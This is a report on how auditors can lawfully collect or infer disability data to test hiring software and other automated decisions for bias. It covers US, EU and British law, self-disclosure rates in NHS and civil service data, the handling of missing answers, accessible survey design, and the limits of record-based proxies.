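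Contractors also had to measure themselves against a goal of 7% disabled employees in each group of similar jobs, or in the whole workforce if they had 100 employees or fewer. The D.C. Circuit's *Associated Builders and Contractors, Inc. v. Shiu* (2014) explains how the department set the goal. The department started with American Community Survey data, in which disabled people made up 5.7% of the civilian labour force. It added 1.7 percentage points for disabled people who had an occupation but had stopped looking for work, and rounded the total of 7.4% down to 7%. It admitted that the survey defined disability more narrowly than the law did, so contractors were comparing answers to one question with a goal derived from a different one.

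The Department of Labor's *Modifications to the Regulations Implementing Section 503 of the Rehabilitation Act* (2026) abolished the form, the related calculations and the goal. The department published it on 21 August with an effective date of 21 September.

The department mainly argues that an invitation to answer is still an inquiry. The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts the employer's question, whatever the applicant does in response, so a box marked "I do not want to answer" makes no difference. The department relies on two appeals court decisions, *Cash v. Smith* (2000) and *EEOC v. C.R. England* (2011), which held that the Act's rules on inquiries do not cover information that employees disclose on their own initiative. It reasons that applicants who answer a question on a form are not disclosing on their own initiative. It also notes that Congress made an exception for voluntary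 medical examinations of employees but none for voluntary questions to applicants. On this reading, the purpose of the question is irrelevant, because the Act does not distinguish between questions for screening and questions for statistics. When a commenter suggested collecting anonymous answers after the offer, the department replied that this too would be an inquiry, and that anonymity would be hard to guarantee in small groups of applicants.

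The contrary reading has a long history. The EEOC's interpretive guidance, printed with its regulations, states that the ban on questions before an offer does not restrict the invitations that Section 503 requires. Courts have also upheld the form. A builders' trade association sued over the requirement in 2013 and lost twice. In *Associated Builders & Contractors, Inc. v. Shiu*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that "affirmative action" includes gathering and analysing data. It also cited congressional reports suggesting that the ban on questions before an offer was never meant to cover data collected under Section 503. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit accepted the department's explanation that it was "nearly impossible" to make even basic assessments of contractors' outreach without such data.

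The Department of Labor now responds that the appeals court deferred to the agency under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court overruled in *Loper Bright* (2024). The department also argues that the appeals court did not consider how Section 503 fits with the later Act's limits on questions. Both points are fair, but without *Chevron*, judges do not have to defer to the department's new interpretation either.

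The department has the better argument on the wording alone. The EEOC's definition of a disability-related question would cover the form, and the exception for affirmative action appears only in guidance, not in the Act. But the history favours the department's critics. Section 503 had been in force for 17 years when Congress passed the Act in 1990. Congress provided that nothing in the new law should be read as applying a lesser standard than the older law or its regulations. The department replies that this provision does not help its critics, because a ban on questions gives disabled people more protection. That depends on whether privacy or measurement protects them better, which the text does not settle.

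The rule removes contractors' duty to ask about disability but does not ban the question. The department writes that it is "not prohibiting contractors from exercising their own legal and business judgment" about asking, and it applies this to applicants as well as to people with offers. *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability* (Goldstein, 2026), a summary from the law firm Littler, overstates the rule when it tells employers that they may no longer invite applicants to self-identify. The advice still makes sense as a precaution, because the agency that inspects contractors has said in print that the question violates federal law. Goldstein also points out that some contractors have state or local obligations to collect disability data, and could be at risk whether they ask or stop asking.

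Contractors who still ask about disability have also lost some legal protection. The EEOC's interpretive guidance protects invitations to self-identify "as required" by Section 503, but the regulations no longer require any, so contractors can no longer argue that another federal rule obliged them to ask. Their best remaining argument is the 1995 permission for employers to ask if they voluntarily use the information to benefit disabled people.

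Contractors must still do outreach and review their job requirements, and the Department of Labor confirms that they may actively recruit disabled people. They must also ask applicants whether they are protected veterans and, after an offer, which kind. One kind is "disabled veteran", so some contractors will continue to hold a label that mentions disability. But that label depends on military compensation or discharge, and leaves out everyone whose disability has no connection with military service.

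### When one person's case is enough

An applicant who believes software rejected them because of a disability may not need an impact ratio. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers from using criteria that "screen out or tend to screen out" either one disabled person or a group of them, unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. In *Gonzales v. City of New Braunfels* (1999), a federal appeals court accepted that a plaintiff can show an adverse effect on himself rather than on a group. But claims that a neutral practice disadvantages one race or sex usually rest on statistics.

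Suppose one blind applicant cannot finish an online test because it does not work with a screen reader. The selection rate for disabled applicants would hardly change, but that applicant could still have a claim. Meeting the 0.80 threshold would be no defence, and the Department of Labor confirms that the guidelines that set it do not apply to disability under Section 503. The applicant must still identify the criterion that excluded them and connect it to their disability, which is difficult when the software is secret.

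*Mobley v. Workday* is testing how much an applicant must know. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software, in 2023. Duane Morris, a law firm, reports that after two rounds of motions to dismiss, his claims went ahead on the theory that the software had a disparate impact (a worse effect on a group, intended or not) by race, age and disability. Another plaintiff, who joined later and has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the software used employment gaps, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. The plaintiffs say these are "commonly correlated" with such conditions, according to HR Dive. *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge, Rita Lin, let the plaintiffs amend certain disability claims in March 2026.

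On 22 June Lin let the amended claim proceed, for that plaintiff and for others in a similar position. HR Dive reports that the new complaint better connected her rejections to screening based on leave and treatment. Maatman, Brown and Underwood call the theory proxy discrimination in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. If the theory succeeds, a company could be liable for the effect of data that correlates with disability even if it never recorded who was disabled.

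The ruling allows the claim to continue but does not decide whether Workday discriminated. The age claim has gone further. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Lin found that common evidence could resolve how the software affected applicants over 40, and allowed Mobley to notify others who might join. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal early on that claim, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026). Common evidence about disability would be harder to produce, because application records often show or imply age but rarely disability.

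Private lawsuits now matter more. Bloomberg Government reports that an April 2025 executive order directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The order did not change the Act, so applicants can still bring disparate impact claims themselves.

### New York City and the states

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The employer must publish a summary with selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The law sets no minimum ratio. It omits disability because it takes its categories from the EEO-1, a federal report on the race, ethnicity and sex of companies' staff. In July 2026 the EEOC proposed abolishing the EEO-1 requirement,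 according to the Department of Labor. The city's rule lists the categories itself, so the audits would probably continue even if the EEO-1 ended.

The law still helps disabled applicants by requiring employers to tell candidates in advance that they will use such a tool, and to explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. An auditor may also add disability to the required categories, but would need disability labels to do so, and the federal limits on asking about disability would apply.

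At least two states have broader rules in force. Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating on a protected ground, including disability. Under California's rules on automated decisions in employment, in force since October 2025, a system that measures reaction time or dexterity may discriminate against people with certain disabilities. The rules also make evidence of anti-bias testing relevant when an employer defends itself. Neither state requires employers to collect disability data for an audit. As Maatman and colleagues explain, Lin also allowed claims in *Mobley* under California's employment discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. Those claims concern sex, race and age, but the same reasoning could help disabled applicants who live outside the state.

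### The European Union

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from processing special category data unless an exception applies. The list of categories in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* includes health data, and the GDPR's preamble gives disability as an example of health information. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 also covers data that reveals a sensitive characteristic indirectly. An auditor therefore needs an exception whether they ask people about disability or predict it from benefit claims.

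Explicit consent is one exception, but data protection authorities doubt that people can freely refuse an employer. Another exception covers duties under employment law. France and Germany, for example, set disability quotas for larger employers, which therefore hold records of staff with an officially recognised disability. An employer would need a separate justification for using those records in an audit, and the records don't cover rejected applicants. Article 9(2)(g), the exception the AI Act relies on, allows processing for reasons of substantial public interest if EU or national law provides a basis and suitable safeguards.

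Article 10(5) of the original AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, let providers (the companies that develop a system) use special category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. That class includes most recruitment software. Employers and public agencies that only used a system could not rely on Article 10(5). The lawmakers' justification, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 70*, was to protect people from the discrimination that biased AI might cause. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses the provision as a response to a clash between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

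Article 10(5) never applied, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted it with effect from 27 July 2026, six days before it was due to start, and replaced it with the broader Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may still rely on the permission, which now also covers providers of all other AI systems and models, and deployers, the organisations that use them. Barcelona's employment agency, whose audit had no disability field, could use Article 4a as a deployer. The newly covered organisations may rely on it only if the bias they suspect is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The preamble gives the example of scoring tools for public permits that exclude certain groups.

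The European Commission wanted to relax "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers in January 2026 to keep the stricter test, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that lawmakers kept it. The European Disability Forum's *EDF Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026) disputes EU leaders' description of the wider package as technical simplification.

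Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet all six of its conditions, as well as the ordinary rules of the GDPR:

- **Alternatives.** Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- **Re-use and security.** The organisation limits re-use by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
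- **Access.** Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation controls and documents their access.
- **Other parties.** Nobody else receives the data or gains access to it.
- **Deletion.** The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- **Records.** It writes down why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

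An auditor investigating selection rates can probably satisfy the condition on alternatives. Synthetic applicants can show how software reacts to a mention of disability, but not how many real disabled applicants it rejected. Anonymised records would work if they kept each decision with the disability label, but someone must first process identifiable data to create them.

The ban on access by other parties is a bigger obstacle. An employer often holds applicants' answers while the software company holds their scores, and Article 4a does not let either send the disability data to the other. The article also does not mention independent auditors. An auditor could perhaps work inside the employer's own systems as an authorised person, but the text does not make clear whether an outside firm would still count as another party. Because the data must be deleted, an employer that has corrected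 a bias may have to ask everyone again if the provider updates the software a year later. The employer can keep group totals that do not identify anybody, but a regulator could not use them to check the original labels.

Article 4a permits the processing of disability data to look for bias, but expressly does not require deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for it. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias, but the same regulation postponed that duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for recruitment, public benefits and the other uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A hiring tool already on the market in December 2027 will be exempt until its design changes significantly, although tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Lawmakers made the permission available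 earlier so that providers could prepare. Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection* dates the permission to 2 February 2025, presumably because the chapter that now contains Article 4a has applied since then, but an organisation that processed disability data before July 2026 would be unwise to rely on that date.

### Britain

Britain, where Article 4a does not apply, has a simpler permission. The UK kept the GDPR's ban on processing health data, but its Data Protection Act 2018 makes an exception for equality monitoring. An organisation may process health data where necessary to find out whether people with different states of physical or mental health receive equal opportunity or treatment, in order to promote or maintain equality. The exception covers any organisation and any kind of decision, with or without AI. The processing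 need only be necessary, not strictly necessary, and the organisation must have a written policy on how it complies and when it deletes the data.

Under this condition, the organisation may not use the data for decisions about a particular person, may not cause anyone substantial damage or distress, and must stop processing a person's data if they object in writing and give it reasonable time to stop. The limit on individual decisions suits an audit because it keeps the labels away from recruiters. But if the audit suggests the software wrongly rejected a blind applicant, the employer cannot use this condition to reopen that person's application. Written objections could make the data less representative if disabled people object more often than others.

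Section 60 of Britain's Equality Act 2010, like the American Act, generally forbids employers to ask about an applicant's health before offering work. But it expressly exempts questions asked to monitor the diversity of applicants, which the American Act does not. A British employer can therefore put a voluntary monitoring question alongside its application form without the legal doubt that American contractors now face.

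The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act, gives public bodies a further reason to ask about disability. It requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity, including for disabled people. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a police force had breached the duty because it never took reasonable steps to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The same reasoning should apply to disability. The duty does not prescribe a method, so a public body might satisfy it with accessibility tests or matched-pair tests. But an agency that uses software to decide benefit claims, and has never checked how disabled claimants fare, would find it hard to show that it had met the duty. The duty does not cover private employers unless they carry out public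 functions.

### What is permitted at each stage

| Stage | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a job offer | No disability questions. EEOC guidance allows voluntary invitations for affirmative action, but the Labor Department thinks the Act forbids them. | Article 4a allows processing that is strictly necessary to find and correct AI bias, under six conditions. National law may limit questions. | Employers may ask for diversity monitoring and a few other purposes. |
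| After an offer, before work starts | Employers may ask everyone entering the same type of job, and must keep the answers confidential. | Article 4a applies in the same way. | The ban on health questions has ended. The monitoring condition governs use of the answers. |
| During employment | Questions must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. EEOC guidance also allows voluntary invitations for affirmative action. | Article 4a applies in the same way. Some employers also hold disability quota records. | The monitoring condition allows surveys and analysis, but not decisions about individuals. |
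| Inferring disability at any stage | No clear rule. Before an offer, employers may not ask third parties what they could not ask the applicant. | An inferred label is special category data, so Article 4a or another exception must cover it. | An inferred label needs the same legal basis as an answer. |

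## Asking people whether they are disabled

An employer that asks its staff whether they are disabled may learn about only a minority of those who are. NHS trusts, which run England's public hospitals and many other health services, ask employees about disability and keep the answers on an electronic staff record. According to NHS England's *NHS Workforce Disability Equality Standard* (2024), 5.7% of trust employees had declared a disability on that record by March 2024. In the 2023 staff survey, 25.05% of respondents from NHS trusts reported a physical or mental condition or illness that had lasted or they expected to last at least 12 months.

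Reluctance to disclose does not explain the whole gap, because the survey asks the broader question about health conditions. Only 48% of staff responded, and those with a condition may have been more willing to respond. But even if nobody who didn't respond had a condition, the people who reported one would make up about 12% of all staff, twice the share on record.

### How many people disclose

Individual NHS trusts record between 2.6% and 16% of their staff as disabled, a wider range than differences in health are likely to explain. The table below adds figures for one trust in northern England, from RDaSH's *Workforce disability equality standard (WDES) annual report 2025* (2025), and for 196 US employers, from the National Organization on Disability's *Disability in the Workplace* (2024). The last row comes from Markson (2026), in *Civil Service Statistics 2026*.

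| Workforce | Where people answered | Disabled, or with a long-term condition |
|---|---|---|
| NHS trusts in England | Staff record | 5.7% |
| NHS trusts in England | Staff survey | 25.05% |
| RDaSH | Staff record | 9.88% |
| RDaSH | Staff survey | 27.1% |
| 196 US employers | Employees' self-identification | 4.5% |
| 196 US employers | Applicants' self-identification | 9.3% |
| 196 US employers | New recruits' self-identification | 8.26% |
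| UK Civil Service | Declaration to the employer | 18.4% |

The US employers volunteered for the survey, which is also how employers enter for a disability inclusion award, so a typical employer probably records fewer disabled people. The *2025 Disability Index Report* (2025), from Disability:IN, a US non-profit that scores companies on inclusion, gives a median international rate of 3.5% of employees and reports no overall rise that year.

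At the 196 employers, the proportion of disabled people was about twice as high among applicants as among employees. This may be because applicants answer the question when they apply, while an employee's record may hold an answer from years earlier, or none. But the employers may also have rejected disabled applicants more often or lost disabled staff sooner, and the totals alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

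The Civil Service figure doubled from 9.2% in 2016 and now exceeds the disabled share of the economically active working-age population. So low disclosure to an employer is not inevitable, although some of the rise may come from recruitment or changes in people's health.

### Why people withhold an answer

Many disabled people expect to be worse off if they disclose their disability. Aboulafia and colleagues describe fear of discrimination, which they think is especially relevant on job applications, and strong stigma in some communities, particularly about mental illness. People who become disabled later in life may be grieving or in denial. Others doubt that they are "disabled enough" and feel guilty about claiming a label they associate with limited resources.

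The fear of rejection is reasonable, given the field experiment with job applications that Trewin describes. People already in work may also see how their disabled colleagues are treated. In the NHS staff survey, 14.6% of disabled staff said that a manager had harassed, bullied or abused them in the past year, compared with 8.2% of other staff.

The US rule that abolished the federal contractors' disability form drew 651 public submissions. In one, a disabled commenter told the Department of Labor that many employees with non-obvious disabilities, including the commenter, had often chosen not to disclose them. The commenter said that some feared stigma and others did not trust the process to lead to real change, and that companies treated the government's hiring goal as a "box-checking exercise".

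Another commenter, who had worked professionally with the contractor rules, described pressure to disclose instead. People with visible disabilities often felt they had no real choice, and some with non-obvious disabilities disclosed because they feared that silence would look dishonest. If this is common, some people in a dataset of voluntary answers did not feel free to refuse.

The department cited both accounts in support of abolishing the form, but neither shows how common each motive is. Other commenters believed that the form had reduced stigma and signalled that employers were open to disabled workers. The Institute for Workplace Equality (2025), an association of large federal contractors, reports that people became more willing to disclose as its members' workplaces grew more accepting. This report is based on members' impressions rather than measurements, but it fits the commenter's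 complaint, because people have more reason to answer if they have seen earlier answers lead to changes.

### Who asks, when, and with what promise

The person asking should have no power over the person answering. An independent auditor or survey firm meets that condition better than a recruiter, but applicants may ignore a message from a firm they don't know, so the employer should tell them in advance to expect it. When the US government introduced the contractors' form in 2013, it argued that uniform wording would reassure disabled people that the request was routine and that the employer was legally required to make it. Now that the form is gone, employers that still ask must write their own wording and reassure people themselves.

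The auditor needs answers that everyone gave at the same stage, before the decision being audited. Contractors had to ask both before and after a job offer, which gave successful applicants a second chance to disclose. In the earlier example of 5,000 applicants, 500 of them disabled, suppose that 200 of the 500 disclose on the application form and the software advances 20 of those 200, or 10%. If the employer asks again at the interview and 15 more of the people it advanced disclose, the auditor will count 35 of 215 disabled applicants as advanced, or 16%. The software's decisions are the same, but the disparity looks smaller because rejected applicants were not asked again.

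Late disclosure can also exaggerate a disparity. Disabled NHS staff entered formal proceedings for poor performance at about twice the rate of their colleagues (0.29% against 0.14%). Managers may have treated them unfairly, but some employees may have declared a disability only when their jobs were at risk and they needed an adjustment. An auditor can check this if the employer keeps every answer with its date.

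The Scottish Government (2025) warns that its figures for new employees are less certain because the share of staff who declare whether they are disabled rises with time in the job. The rise could reflect growing trust, repeated reminders or the departure of people who never answered. US contractors had to ask employees only every five years, with one reminder in between, which left long gaps between prompts for people whose conditions come and go.

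The text around the question can address some of the doubts that stop people from answering. Someone unsure whether they are "disabled enough" may answer if the form says that they need no diagnosis, benefit claim or request for an adjustment. The contractors' form used a single "yes" for present or past disability, which suited US law, but an auditor investigating an inaccessible test would need to know about current difficulties.

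The form should also state who will see people's answers, what the auditor will use them for and when the auditor will delete them. Aboulafia and colleagues recommend collecting only the data the project needs, using it only for the purpose people agreed to, and deleting it on request. These measures don't address the concern of the commenter who expected nothing to change, but the employer could do so by committing in advance to publish the results and its response to them.

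Answers about disability are safer in a system that recruiters cannot open and the screening software cannot read. Recruiters should not see whether someone answered either, because a refusal may also influence them. The Institute for Workplace Equality argues that nobody could use the answers in hiring or promotion because contractors kept them confidential and away from decision-makers. This is too confident, since a rule against misuse does not prevent it. A lawyer who commented on the Labor Department's proposal was worried about the liability if hiring managers used the information improperly.

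Comparing figures from different employers cannot establish which of these choices matters most, because employers differ in many ways at once. An employer could instead run an experiment, randomly giving half of the 5,000 applicants a form with a short confidentiality notice and the other half a form that also names the independent auditor and the deletion date. With 2,500 people in each group, if 8% of the first group and 11% of the second answered "yes", the difference would almost certainly be too large to put down to chance.

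### "No", "prefer not to say" and blank

A person who answers "no" has said that they are not disabled, while one who chooses "prefer not to say" has read the question and declined to answer. A person who leaves it blank may also be declining, or may never have seen the question, been unable to operate the form or joined before the employer began asking. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Statistics data browser (2025)* (2025) labels employees who actively declined as "Undeclared" and those who made no declaration as "Unknown".

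Suppose the 5,000 applicants answered as follows.

| Answer | Applicants | Advanced to interview | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| No | 3,300 | 726 | 22% |
| Prefer not to say | 500 | 54 | 10.8% |
| Blank | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

Comparing "yes" with "no" gives an impact ratio of 10 / 22 = 0.45. If the auditor counts everyone who did not say "yes" as not disabled, the comparison group becomes 4,800 people with a selection rate of 19.4%, and the ratio rises to 0.52. Combining only the refusals and blanks gives an "unknown" group with a rate of 13.6%, which hides that people who declined to answer were selected almost as rarely as those who said "yes". Many of them may therefore be disabled. If most of the blanks come from one version of the web page, the form may be faulty, and the employer should record whether each applicant reached the question.

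Removing the "prefer not to say" option would not solve the problem. Some people who wanted to keep their status private would leave the question blank. Others would answer "no", and the auditor could no longer identify them.

NHS England merges refusals and blanks but does not count them as "no". It had no answer for 14.3% of staff, so it reports that the disabled share of the workforce could be anywhere from 5.7% to 20.0%. Even the top of that range is below the 25.05% in the staff survey. Unless the survey greatly overstates the share of staff with long-term conditions, some staff recorded as "no" must have one. They may not think of it as a disability, or it may have begun after they answered.

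Missing answers also distort comparisons between groups and over time. Only 2.4% of NHS doctors had declared a disability, against 5.8% of other clinical staff, but the status of 21.0% of doctors was unknown, against 13.4% of the others, so the true share could be higher among doctors. Across all trusts, the declared share rose from 3.1% in 2018 to 5.7% in 2024, while the unknown share fell from 25.4% to 14.3%. Among people who gave an answer, the disabled share rose from about 4.2% to 6.7%, so the increase is real but smaller than it first appears.

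Some statisticians withhold results when too few people answer. MOD (2026), the statistical release on civil servants in Britain's defence ministry, calculates a declaration rate, the share of staff who answer "yes" or "no" rather than refusing or leaving the question blank. It gives no disability share for staff aged 16 to 29, whose declaration rate was below 60%. For the whole workforce, the *Civil servants biannual diversity dashboard report* (2025) put the disability declaration rate at 60.5% in October 2025, the lowest of any characteristic and 6.3 percentage points lower than two years earlier.

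A minimum response rate prevents the worst comparisons but is a crude test of data quality. A dataset in which 55% of people answered could be sound if the other answers are missing by accident, while one with a 65% response rate could be badly misleading if most of the people who didn't answer are disabled. An auditor should publish the selection rate for each type of answer before trying to correct for missing answers.

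### Making the questions accessible

A form that disabled people cannot use will undercount them, however well the auditor words the questions. *Disability inclusion in national surveys* (Cerilli, Varadaraj and colleagues, 2024) examined how US federal surveys handle this problem. The researchers started with 201 surveys run by the health department or the Census Bureau and selected the 30 that were nationally representative, had collected data since 2018 and sampled adults. They read the published documents and sent questions to the administrators, 20 of whom replied.

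As Swenor notes, none of the 30 had an accessibility protocol, which the researchers defined as a plan for including disabled people in data collection that meets federal legal requirements. However, nine provided some accommodations, mostly case by case, and 21 let people respond in more than one way, such as by telephone or on paper. Some of the ten administrators who did not reply may have had unpublished plans.

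The replies show how surveys exclude disabled people. Five administrators said they might provide a sign language interpreter, but most could not guarantee one. The National Survey of Family Growth made no provision for disabled people and barred interpreters and proxies because its questions are sensitive, so respondents had to see and hear well enough to take part alone. Cerilli and colleagues object that professional interpreters are bound to confidentiality. Their argument is persuasive, since a rule meant to protect privacy excluded many deaf people.

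A job applicant who has to ask the recruiter for a different format of a confidential disability form, such as large print, discloses a disability by asking. The auditor should include every format in the original invitation, test the form with screen readers and keyboard-only use, and give applicants a contact outside the employer.

Some people will need help to answer, or someone to answer for them (a proxy). In 2021, proxies helped with 13% of the Medicare Current Beneficiary Survey's community interviews. Cerilli and colleagues consider proxy answers less reliable than a person's own and recommend making accommodations before turning to a proxy. A relative may not know about a person's pain or depression, or may be ashamed to report it. *India's disability estimates* describes household surveys that took disability information from the head of the household or another adult. India's 2011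 census told its staff to ask the disabled person directly if they were present, but its data do not show how often this happened. An auditor can avoid this uncertainty by adding a field that records who answered.

Datasets often leave out people in institutions. Most of the surveys that Cerilli and colleagues studied sampled only people living outside institutions, and Aboulafia and colleagues note that data collectors often leave out group homes, jails and prisons. This may matter little for an audit of office recruitment, but it matters a great deal for software that helps decide who leaves hospital or gets parole. Auditors should ask people in institutions about disability in private, because a care worker or prison officer in the room may have as much power over them as a recruiter has over an applicant.

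### Asking everyone, linking a survey or taking a sample

The simplest design is to use a separate page of the application system to ask all 5,000 applicants whether they are disabled. This is cheap, and the answers can be linked directly to the decision on each applicant. But the employer then holds a named list of disabled applicants, and people who distrust the employer have the most reason not to answer.

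A fully anonymous survey removes that list, but the auditor can no longer tell which respondents the software rejected. The Labor Department made a similar objection to anonymous collection, adding that duplicate or inaccurate answers could creep in. A one-way code deals with much of this. It is a string of characters that a computer calculates from an application number and a secret key, and nobody without the key can work back from the code to the number. The survey could run as follows:

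1. The employer gives an independent survey firm the applicants' contact details and application numbers.
2. The firm turns each number into a code, sends each applicant a personal link and stores the reply under the code.
3. After the employer has made its decisions, it sends them to the firm, which replaces the application numbers with the same codes.
4. The auditor receives codes, answers and decisions, but no names. The firm deletes the key and contact details, and the employer receives only group totals.

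The link also stops anyone from answering twice. But the firm can identify people until it deletes the key, and even afterwards an unusual combination of answers may identify someone. The invitation should therefore promise confidentiality, not anonymity. EU rules on sharing disability data may prohibit using an outside firm. The survey should close before applicants learn the outcome of their applications, because people who have just been rejected may be less willing to help.

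The third design is to question a random sample. The auditor might choose 1,000 of the 5,000 applicants and spend the budget on telephone calls, interpreters and payment for people's time. About 100 of them would be disabled. If the software advanced 10% of those 100, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, compared with under 3 if all 500 disabled applicants had answered. The loss of precision is worth accepting if the extra effort raises the response rate from 40% to 80%, because a larger sample does not correct for the people who don't respond.

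An auditor with a moderate budget can combine the last two designs by sending the coded survey to everyone and following up with a random sample of those who do not reply. If 2,000 people ignore the survey, careful interviews with 200 of them would give a rough idea of how many of the 2,000 are disabled and how the software treated them. Some will refuse the interview too, and the auditor should report how many.

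## Inferring disability from records and behaviour

An auditor who cannot ask people whether they are disabled can sometimes infer it from a proxy, such as a benefit claim, a diagnosis or the way someone uses a computer. Every available proxy misses many disabled people, and each works better for some impairments than for others. For example, when researchers tested health service records on survey respondents, the records identified only 20% to 55% of those with arthritis.

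### Why surnames and addresses do not reveal disability

US law generally stops lenders from asking about race on loans other than mortgages, so auditors of car loans have had to estimate it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described its method in a 2014 paper, *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*. The method starts with the racial make-up of everyone who shares the borrower's surname, and adjusts it for the neighbourhood where the borrower lives:

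P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to a given race. The second is the share of all people of that race who live in the area. The symbol ∝ means the auditor scales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose half the people with a borrower's surname are Black and half are white, and the borrower's neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying each surname share by the matching neighbourhood figure gives 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for Black and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for white, so the borrower has an estimated 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 75% chance of being Black. The auditor can use these probabilities to estimate a gap between Black and white borrowers across thousands of loans without learning any borrower's race.

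The method works because families pass on surnames and many American neighbourhoods are racially segregated. Surnames don't help identify disabled people, because most disabled people share a surname with relatives who are not disabled, and no census table links surnames to disability. Addresses help only a little. If 20% of the adults in one district are disabled and 8% in another, an auditor who knows only the address must give every adult in the first district the same 20% chance of being disabled. Some addresses are more informative, such as residential homes for people with learning disabilities.

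Age is a better predictor, because disability becomes more common as people get older. But an auditor who estimated disability mainly from age would largely be measuring how the system treats older people.

The bureau could also check its estimates against mortgage applications, where lenders record race. Auditors have no comparable benchmark for disability. The standard survey questions and self-identification classify so many people differently that an auditor must first decide which to treat as the truth.

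### Benefits and diagnosis codes

Benefit records have high specificity, because an agency has usually examined each claim. They miss people who never applied, were turned down, or have an impairment that does not meet the programme's test. How many they miss depends on the programme. US Social Security has a strict work test, so its records would identify few disabled job applicants. Britain's Personal Independence Payment does not depend on being out of work, so its records would identify more.

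Diagnosis codes cover more people. Hospitals and insurers record each diagnosis as a standard code, and researchers list the codes they will count as disabilities. Choosing these codes takes judgement. For *Association of Preexisting Disability With Severe Maternal Morbidity or Mortality in Ontario*, the researchers started with lists from earlier studies, then added codes for chronic conditions that a group of 13 clinicians thought likely to limit people's functioning. They could then study a dataset of about 98% of Ontario births without contacting any of the mothers.

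Who is identified as disabled depends as much on the choice of records as on the list of diagnoses. *Alcohol use disorder diagnoses among commercially insured US adults* used insurance claims from 2016 to 2023 to identify seven groups, including blind people, deaf people and people with severe mental illness. It covered adults under 65 who had commercial insurance for at least nine months of the year, so it left out disabled people who rely solely on public insurance. It also identified disability again each year. Someone with a lifelong impairment could therefore drop out of the disabled group in a year when no doctor recorded the diagnosis.

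Even a correct diagnosis code does not show how a condition affects someone. *Development and Internal Validation of a Disability Algorithm for Multiple Sclerosis* notes that researchers had no clinically validated way to use administrative records to measure disability in people with the disease. People with multiple sclerosis get the same code whether they run marathons or cannot leave bed. British law counts both as disabled, but an auditor studying barriers in an online test would need to tell them apart.

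Researchers validate a set of codes by comparing it with better evidence about the same people, such as a clinical assessment or their own answers. *Identifying cases of chronic pain using health administrative data* collects results from such comparisons for several painful conditions.

| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Neck and back disorders | Up to 71% | Up to 89% |
| Arthritis | 20–55% | Over 90% |
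| Fibromyalgia | 32–42% | 94–97% |
| Painful nerve damage | 22–39% | 58–80% |
| Chronic regional pain syndrome | 4–7% | 93–98% |

For irritable bowel syndrome, sensitivity ranged from 11% to 99% across studies. Results vary with the codes researchers choose, how many times a code must appear and which people they test the method on. The neck and back figures come from a study in which everyone already had a chronic pain diagnosis, so they may not hold for the general population. The figures also measure how well records identify a condition, not a disability. Some people with arthritis are not disabled by it, so inferring disability from a diagnosis adds a second source of error.

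A proxy with high specificity can still produce many false positives when most people are not disabled. Suppose an auditor applied a proxy with 40% sensitivity and 95% specificity to the 5,000 job applicants in the earlier example. It would label 200 of the 500 disabled applicants as disabled, along with 225 of the 4,500 others, so more than half of the labelled group would not be disabled. If the software advances 10% of disabled applicants and 20% of the others, the auditor would calculate an impact ratio of about 0.79 instead of 0.50. An auditor who knows the error rates can sometimes correct for this. Without a correction, the ratio would be only just below the 0.80 threshold.

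### Gaps in health records

Better validation would require good disability labels to compare the records with, and US health agencies do not collect them consistently. In a December 2025 report, GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reviewed 12 of the health department's population surveys. Seven did not include the ACS-6, the department's standard set of disability questions, and four of the other five had altered the questions or answer options, which the department's guidance forbids. Only a survey of adults on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, used the ACS-6 unchanged.

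Some of the reasons were sensible: two long-running surveys of older people had used other functional questions since before the ACS-6 existed, and officials feared that a change would discourage long-time participants. But when researchers link medical records to these surveys, the sensitivity they measure will depend on which survey supplies the disability label. GAO also found that the department collects no national data from disabled people on whether they find health care accessible, and has no plans to do so.

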